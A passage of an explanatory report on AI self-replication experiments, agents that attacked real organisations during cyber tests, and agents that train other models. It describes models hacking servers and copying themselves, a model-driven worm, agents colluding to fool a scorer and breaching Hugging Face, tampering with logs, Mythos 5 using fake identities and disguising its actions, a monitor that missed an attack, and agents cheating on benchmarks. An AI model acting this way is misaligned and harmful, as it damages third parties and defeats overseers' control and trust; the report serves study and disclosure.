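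Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight models in a controlled command line, and they succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. A model's score depended more on its efficiency than on its general ability. This benchmark didn't require the models to break into a defended machine either.

### Palisade: servers that attack further servers

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, combined hacking and copying in one experiment in May 2026. Air and colleagues told an agent on one server to break into a second, install a model there and get it running. The second server had a web application with one deliberately planted flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

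The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves to other machines. Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights private, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead.

| Model | Model it copied | Attempts without refusal | Full control of the server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0 |
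| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |

GPT-5.4 installed Qwen in 12 of 36 attempts, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never managed it.

Claude's success rate at copying itself rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Better hacking didn't cause the rise, since even Opus 4 took over the server every time. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights, while Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 attempts but got only six copies to respond. The hard part was installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine, which Opus 4.6 could usually do.

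The percentages exclude refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 attempts, so it made a working copy in only 7% of all attempts. Refusals are weak protection because they were inconsistent and anyone with the weights can train them away.

To test whether copies could make further copies, the researchers directed copies that Qwen3.5-122B had installed on servers to attack new targets, each with a different flaw. The copies succeeded in 9% of attempts on the second target and 6% on the third, again excluding refusals. If each copy had only one try, a chain of copies would get through all three servers in about one in 900 attempts.

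Finally, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The model broke into the second machine and copied itself there, and each new copy then attacked the next machine, through a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it. One chain shows that this can happen but isn't enough to estimate a success rate. If the model's 33% success rate on the first server applied to all three, it would complete such a chain about 4% of the time.

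Air and colleagues acknowledge that their setup made the task easier. The prompt named the target, which had suitable GPUs, enough disk space, and no firewall or monitoring. The target's web application also stored the passwords that gave access to the whole machine, which real web applications rarely do. The researchers expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding GPU servers that the model can reach and break into.

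Outside experts argued that the models' size makes replication difficult. Watkins, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that something as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because it needs so many resources. The experts also expected such large transfers to be noticed on a monitored company network. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit office connection and 13 hours over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at organisations that run AI models. This partly answers the objection, since the servers most worth infecting are often ones where the traffic would look normal. Some agents also downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face on their own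 initiative, so the infected machine did not have to send a large file.

### Toronto: a worm with a model inside

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports how far a worm could spread through a network. The group, led from the University of Toronto, built 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and planted common real-world weaknesses in them. They released the worm 15 times, each time letting it run for seven days without intervening.

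On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the 33-machine network. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 machines is 70%. Their figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses identified. The longest line of copies had seven generations. The worm grew from one machine to about 20 in a week, doubling every 1.6 days on average.

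Only some of these copies included the model. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed an open-weight model there. On weaker machines it installed only the rest of the agent, which sent its queries to an infected GPU machine. This lets the worm run on devices that can't run a model, but it also makes the worm depend on the GPU machines. Guan and colleagues correctly stress that no single machine controls the worm, but in a network with three GPU machines, defenders need to clean only those three to cut the other copies off from a model.

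An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits and stops spreading once owners have patched those flaws. The Toronto worm worked out a method of attack for each machine. Using published advisories, it exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. Such a worm makes long patch delays risky even for flaws that nobody has built into a worm.

Earlier evaluations had found that models small enough to run on one GPU were too weak for this work. Guan and colleagues credit their harness for the better result, because it supplies technical knowledge the model lacks and stores what it has found. They withheld the harness's design, though vetted researchers may later get access. They also gave the worm no means of hiding and informed the Canadian government before publication. Withholding the details was responsible, but for now it prevents outsiders from repeating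 the experiment or judging how much skill a criminal would need to build something similar.

### Anthropic: television boxes and other cheap devices

Both these experiments needed at least some machines with GPUs. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether a model could spread without GPUs. They ran three tests with different models.

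In the first test, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes at about $55 each and divided Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion weights, among them. Each box had four gigabytes of memory and handled two of the model's layers. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second. Zhou and Freeman set this up themselves, according to an account in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), so the test covered only running the model. 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, estimates that the boxes would need 71 to 150 hours for one installation on a new device, enough time to generate 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. No model had finished AISI's office range with fewer than 30 million tokens, which these boxes would take more than two years to generate.

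The second test measured whether Qwen3.5-9B could install another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine kinds of machine, which included a Mac, a gaming PC and a small robotics board. 华尔街见闻 reports that its success rate on connected devices rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% over later generations, once each new agent received its predecessors' notes and could learn from their failures. Letting it consult Claude Opus 4.8 made no difference, because it could not formulate useful questions when it got stuck.

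The third test covered the whole cycle on eight emulated Android devices. The researchers planted the worm on the first device. GLM-5.2 then had to find neighbouring devices, break into them, install Llama and start the next generation of the worm. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

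Zhou and Freeman left open a maintenance connection that required no login on every device, so they call their results an upper bound. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes their summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Critics went further, arguing that the tests were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the results do not show self-replication (summarised in the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). On the definition used here, they are right that the third test does not show self-replication. GLM-5.2 controlled the process but put a different, much weaker model on the devices, so switching off the machine that ran GLM-5.2 would have ended the spread.

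Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, those with under 30 billion weights will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and replicators that carry their own weights may follow soon after. They base this on an index of general ability, on which small open models have gained about 13.7 points a year, but as 虎嗅网 notes, a score on that index does not translate directly into success at attacks. Palisade's results fit the trend but do not prove it. Qwen3.5-35B made no copies in 25 attempts, and its successor made four in 31. If the two models were equally good, there would still be about a 9% chance that all four successes came from the newer one.

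A model that fits on a single cheap device is much weaker still. Saxton put one with a billion weights on the small computer that controls his house, which has as much memory as one of the TV boxes. Its output described switching on a garage light that does not exist. This is one man's evening experiment, but it shows why Zhou and Freeman needed 15 boxes.

In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat less novel than it seems, possibly because criminals were taking over TV boxes long before these experiments. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, had more than two million at its peak, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. In groups of 15, two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Together they would do the work of only about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU, which would rent for $100 to $160 an hour in total at the prices Air and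 colleagues give. An attacker would build such a network because it has no central machine to switch off, not for its computing power.

### Which steps each experiment covered

| Experiment | Gain a machine | Move the weights | Run them | Repeat | Survive removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | Access supplied | Yes | Yes | In some runs | Copied itself before a shutdown |
| RepliBench (AISI), 2025 | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | No | Separate tasks |
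| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Yes, with a planted flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | Yes, with planted flaws | To GPU machines only | On GPU machines only | Yes | No |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Yes, with no login | A smaller model's | A smaller model's | Yes | No |

The last column is the emptiest. No one in the 2026 experiments was trying to find and remove the copies.

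### The arithmetic of spread

Copies multiply if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before defenders remove it. This average, which epidemiologists also use for infections, is the number of attempts per copy times the success rate. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs 17 attempts to average more than one new copy. It needs four attempts at 33% and two at 81%.

A successful replication took Palisade's agents 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of ten days for the median time companies take to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days, and even a low success rate of 6% would produce about 14 more copies. A lack of suitable machines would therefore limit a worm's spread long before detection did.

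How fast the numbers grow depends on timing. Suppose each copy makes a new one every four days and defenders remove each copy after ten days, both on average. The number of copies then grows at a rate of

1/4 − 1/10 = 0.15 per day

and doubles every ln 2 / 0.15 ≈ 4.6 days. Four days per copy is within the 71 to 150 hours estimated for the TV boxes, and Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a doubling time of days.

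| New copy every | Removal after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | Never | Doubles every 2.8 days |
| 4 days | 10 days | Doubles every 4.6 days |
| 8 days | 10 days | Doubles every 28 days |
| 4 days | 4 days | No growth |
| 4 days | 3 days | Halves every 8.3 days |

Defenders can slow the spread without stopping every attempt. In the third row, halving the rate at which attempts succeed lengthens the doubling time from less than a week to four weeks. This is the reasoning behind measures such as Britain's ban on weak default passwords in new devices, which 华尔街见闻 mentions as a way to push the number of new copies per copy below one.

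At these rates, a single copy has a 40% chance of dying out along with all its descendants. If an attacker releases ten copies at once, the chance that all ten and their descendants die out falls to about one in 10,000. If the number of copies doubles every 4.6 days, one surviving copy would become 133,000 in about 11 weeks, unless vulnerable devices ran out first.

The example is too favourable to a worm on TV boxes, because one copy of Gemma needs 15 of them. If the model had to work out how to install itself on each box separately, making a new copy would take six weeks to three months, and removal after ten days would end the spread. The model could probably reuse its first solution on identical boxes. But a group also stops working when it loses a box, unless it has spares. If owners unplug each box once every 100 days on average, a group of 15 loses one about every week.

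### Why ordinary machines would be different

The success rates in these calculations come from machines that researchers had prepared, so they roughly measure success against suitable targets. Most machines are not suitable. Suppose one in 50 servers has a flaw the model can exploit, and one in 100 has the right GPU and enough free space. If the two are unrelated, a 33% success rate in the laboratory becomes 0.0066% against a server picked at random, and a copy would need about 15,000 attempts to replace itself. It could rule out most of those servers quickly, but searching so many makes it easier to detect, which shortens the time until it is removed.

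Real networks also have defences the experiments left out. In some of the ARTEX attacks, endpoint protection blocked agents partway, and a worm would have to get past such software again on every machine that has it.

Other differences favour the attacker. Air and colleagues did not tune their harness or train any model for the task, and their open-weight models were small. By July, the much larger Kimi K3 had completed AISI's office range, although a model of that size needs far more hardware for each copy. Attackers can also wait for a flaw that many servers share. When the PHP flaws became public, millions of servers were vulnerable in the same week. Few of those servers have GPUs, but the Toronto design needs only some machines with GPUs.

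Early incidents are therefore most likely on a network with many similar machines, a few GPU servers and no close monitoring, such as a university's. The scarcity of GPUs still gives considerable protection across the open internet, but that protection will weaken as models get smaller and GPUs become more common.

### Copying without orders

In all the 2026 experiments, a person told the model to spread. The results are enough to judge the danger from criminals, who can give the same instruction. The danger of a model escaping on its own also depends on how likely it is to try to spread without being told, and there is less evidence about that.

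Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although models' success rate on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have provoked such attempts. In a 2025 study, more than half of the models tried to replicate when given access to a computer cluster and put under pressure to keep a service running. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus took the chance to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents that said its maker would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in 0.5% of trials. The researchers designed these situations to elicit the behaviour, so the percentages do not predict what a model would do in ordinary use. Agents have since attacked real systems unasked during tests, but breaking into a system is not the same as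 installing a copy there.

### Replication in developers' safety policies

While success rates were rising, the two leading American developers stopped treating replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's first policy listed replication among the abilities that would require ASL-3, the company's third level of protection. The October 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" instead. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations, but ASL-3 would not be required automatically. The early 2026 version removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Air and colleagues record no reason for that change.

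In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication from its tracked categories, which can hold up a release, to its research categories. It explained that research categories could involve severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to undo.

There is a fair argument for both decisions. Copying does no damage until the copies do something harmful. A model that can hack its way from server to server would probably reach OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold first, and OpenAI still tracks that category. The models that actually copied themselves in these experiments were also open-weight, and neither company's policy covers those. Claude and GPT could copy themselves only if someone stole their weights.

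But at least three of OpenAI's criteria now look easier to meet than they did in 2025. Palisade and the Toronto group have measured replication, a worm that reasons about each target is new, and a population of copies with no central machine would be very hard to remove. Live in the Future, a website, points out that Palisade published its results three months after Anthropic dropped the threshold. Its claim that Anthropic's own model could replicate four times out of five is overstated, since Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen rather than copying itself. Makers of closed models still have a reason to keep testing for the skill, because a criminal could use a model like Opus to plant a weaker one that nobody can switch off.

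Both companies still have to assess self-replication before they release a model, because they have signed the EU's code of practice.

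## Investigations of AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

In the replication experiments, researchers told the models to break in and spread. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people without being told to attack them. The agents were all doing hacking exercises at the time and had instructions to attack other targets. These cases are the best evidence so far on AI agents' propensity to launch such attacks, but only for agents that are already hacking.

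### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began running the ExploitGym benchmark with tens of thousands of agents at once. The company meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal package store. Agents stuck on the benchmark's many impossible tasks searched the store for ways to cheat and noticed traces of one another. On the evening of 8 July one of them left a request for help in the store, and others answered.

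According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the hidden text that proves success on any task. But they had read the paper on the benchmark and concluded that an automated judge would check how they got the text. They spent days trying to fool this judge, although OpenAI had not set one up.

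This effort led the agents to attack Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and datasets, looking for records that would reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to read files from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. By early on 12 July they had spread through much of the company's infrastructure and reached private records and code. Many of the roughly 700 agents involved stopped running at the same moment that night, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

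METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Stealing answers was a lesser aim, since many were already sure that their tasks had no answers to steal. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some risked their own score to run experiments that could help only other agents, so seeking a high score does not fully explain their behaviour. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour, but METR's agreement with the company did not allow it to investigate.

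More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack joined in. This rate does not represent agents in general, because most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the board, and those that did were usually looking for ways to cheat. At least one agent refused to take part and described the activity as malicious, in a passage that readers discussed on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

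At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. As far as METR could tell, the tampering was aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but a false record would mislead a human investigator just as well.

METR's account has other limits. Its team had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information. The roughly 1,300 records were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attackers ran on that same model (the rest ran on an unreleased research model), and METR found that it often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. One LessWrong commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and proposed a law to compel access after serious incidents. In Planned Obsolescence's *The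 Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal view that the attack was "a major warning shot".

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic paused its cyber tests on 23 July, according to Forkast, and a week later reported three incidents. It had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four incidents across seven runs. Seven in 481 million is not a meaningful incident rate, because many of the scanned records had nothing to do with hacking.

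Claude's instructions in all seven runs described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A single outside firm had built all the tests. Forkast identifies it as Irregular, which later tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently scanners that security companies use to check new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a real company's database.
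- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's in four runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

PyPI removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic notified everyone affected. The company at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its makers intend). It retracted that in September, writing that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

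### The UK institute's test

In late July, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

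Some of the actions were less serious. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six real internet services, getting past four checks meant to keep out bots. It used the accounts to attack its assigned practice network. In four runs, Mythos 5 also put its attack tools on the public internet through similar services.

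AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had not told them to use the access only for that purpose. The activity began on 25 July. Security staff noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network, and shut everything down within about an hour.

### Faulty tests and missing safeguards

All three organisations made mistakes that gave the agents an opportunity to attack. OpenAI's mistake is the hardest to excuse because the company had a warning. Agents had gained administrator rights over the package store on 26 June, and their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. The company repaired the flaw, replaced the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents were leaving messages in the new store.

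Agents also seem more likely to try forbidden solutions when a task has no legitimate one. At OpenAI, most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

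The testers had also switched off the cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions, to measure what the models could do. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing classifiers. Anthropic later ran its safeguards on the records of its three main incidents. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. METR thought classifiers would probably have stopped many of the actions against Hugging Face, but it did not test this.

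That is good evidence that safeguards could have prevented the damage, but it does not explain why the agents chose these targets. The safeguards are now also a legal issue. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable. In October, CBS News had reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents.

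### Did the models take real targets for simulated ones?

Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described its targets as part of a simulation. This was a reasonable starting assumption in Anthropic's tests because it was in the instructions. If the model had only been misled, better evidence should have corrected that assumption and then changed the model's behaviour.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, while working on the task, the model had clearly recognised such signs only about 1% of the time.

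Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model settled on the PyPI plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

AISI's researchers found the same pattern in a harsher test, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They restarted the worst UK run at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, using a simulator to supply all the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. They also edited the summary that served as the model's memory of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements which suggested or stated outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.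 After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25.

The model's arguments that it was in a simulation were often poor. It treated a project file for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep one. In 12% of its answers it cited dates in 2026 as suspicious, though 2026 was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that all of them favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no single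 cause.

A false belief that the environment was simulated therefore explains only part of what Mythos 5 did. It does not explain the attacks by Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often.

Models' claims that they are in a simulation also make monitoring harder. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

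### Carrying on despite knowing better

The clearest evidence that agents will pursue a task despite recognising the harm comes from the Hugging Face case, where METR could read the agents' reasoning as they joined. Mythos 5's answers in the UK replay also suggest this, but they are weaker evidence because a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what drives its actions, and because the results depend on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm a real person. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

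Anthropic's results suggest that Mythos 5 tended to continue what it was already doing. In replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more steps since reading it.

This may also explain an apparent conflict between the two investigations. In one of Anthropic's replays, adding a line that said the server was on the public internet always stopped the model from using its original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated one. In AISI's replays, 16 additions made no difference. Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just received, before the model had committed to the plan, while AISI put its additions in a long summary when the attack was already well under way. Neither group tested this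 explanation directly. If it is right, a warning at the start of a day-long task offers little protection hours later.

None of the investigators found that a model pursued any goal beyond completing its task or, at OpenAI, helping other agents with theirs. Anthropic reported that Claude did not try to hide evidence or work with other agents in any of its four incidents. But in the UK test, Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity and left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge.

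### How newer models behaved

To find out how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting after several failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
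| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while each newer OpenAI model did worse than the last, but both trends are uncertain. The newer Claude models may have behaved well because they suspected that their conduct was being tested, which they did much more often than Mythos 5 (only 2% of runs). Astra stated in 89% of runs that the simulator's results were made up, so it might act differently on a real network. The last column also gives reason to doubt GPT-5.5's perfect score, since a model that holds back because an attack looks difficult may go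 ahead when it looks easy.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much worse in Anthropic's own reconstruction of the PyPI incident. They took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, though only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 took such actions in roughly 80% of runs. The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 varied greatly with the scenario, from at most 1% to about 30%, and neither figure is a good estimate of how often they would attack somebody in ordinary work.

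AISI found no consistent relationship between how capable a model was and how much it cheated in AISI's cyber tests. However, a more capable model can do more damage if it does break the rules.

### Did any model copy itself?

None of the three organisations reported that a model had copied its own weights to another machine, though open-weight models have done so in laboratories when told to. However, METR's investigation did not cover the period between 13 and 19 July, when OpenAI's agents compromised more of the company's own systems.

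The agents passed on their work to other agents. At OpenAI, the agent that started the main message board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. After 13 July, a later group of OpenAI's agents found the old message board and began signing their messages with a method that the first group had invented. At AISI, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Work can persist in this way without stolen weights or spare GPUs, but only as long as the laboratory keeps starting new agents.

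## Studies of models that train other models

AI agents now do part of the work of making new models. The phrase "training other models" in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act could cover three things, none of which involves copying existing weights. A model can do the research and engineering that produces its successors. Another model can learn skills from its outputs, which is called distillation. A model can also pass on hidden traits through the data it generates.

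### Agents that train small models

Developers first train a base model to continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training by themselves. Each agent had ten hours on a single H100 GPU to improve one of four small base models on one of seven tests. It had internet access but was given no training data or starter code. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model.

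In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 was given the task of improving a Gemma model's programming. Its first training attempt used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a problem with a missing file and trained the model again. The Gemma model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and running the agent cost $4.62.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall. The table gives average scores across the four base models, in per cent.

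| Test | Before training | After training by Opus 4.6 | Developers' official versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
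| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The gain was real but narrow, with about a third of it coming from function calling, even though a point on that test counts only a third as much toward the average as a point in competition mathematics. The science score is about what random guessing would produce. When Rank and colleagues showed the untrained models a few worked examples, the models' average rose to 18.1%, so much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models how to format an answer.

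The agents sometimes beat professionals on individual tests. One agent trained a Gemma model to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. But the agent worked only on function calling, while Google was building a general-purpose model.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of making one, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. A language model checked runs for forbidden data or substituted models, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

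By November the scores were much higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, which scored 4.5% untrained and 44.8% in its official version. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the untrained score to 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap. Opus 4.6 had closed only 36% of the gap in March, but that figure is an average over all four models, so the two are only loosely comparable. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, raised the score to 30.3%, almost the same as the 30.8% achieved by Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's recent closed models.

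Several groups have raised scores by giving agents a more orderly routine for finding data, training and keeping records. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates practice tasks, so that a model can learn the skill of post-training rather than rely on a better harness.

### Agents as alignment researchers

It is easier to improve a model's test score than its conduct, at least when nobody has a good measure of the conduct. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that looked for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception, in small models. The agents could check their progress on a benchmark for each failure. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

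Anthropic gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to attempt the same problems. It reported that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and the target, while the researchers closed 20%. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

Eight hours is a short time for research, and the agents' advantage came from repeated testing. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine agents worked in parallel on how to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. After a combined 800 hours of work, they closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, a rate at which few laboratories could hire a researcher.

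Both studies concern problems that a computer can score. Much of a laboratory's research is deciding which problem to work on and whether a score is meaningful. An agent that is very good at raising scores could still make these decisions badly. Anthropic limited its August conclusion to failures that researchers already understand well.

### Has AI doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic?

Estimates of a laboratory's overall progress rely on judgement as well as scores. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that METR would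 not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The difference could mean Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

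Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no change in the trend before or after it. The unreleased internal models fit a faster trend better.

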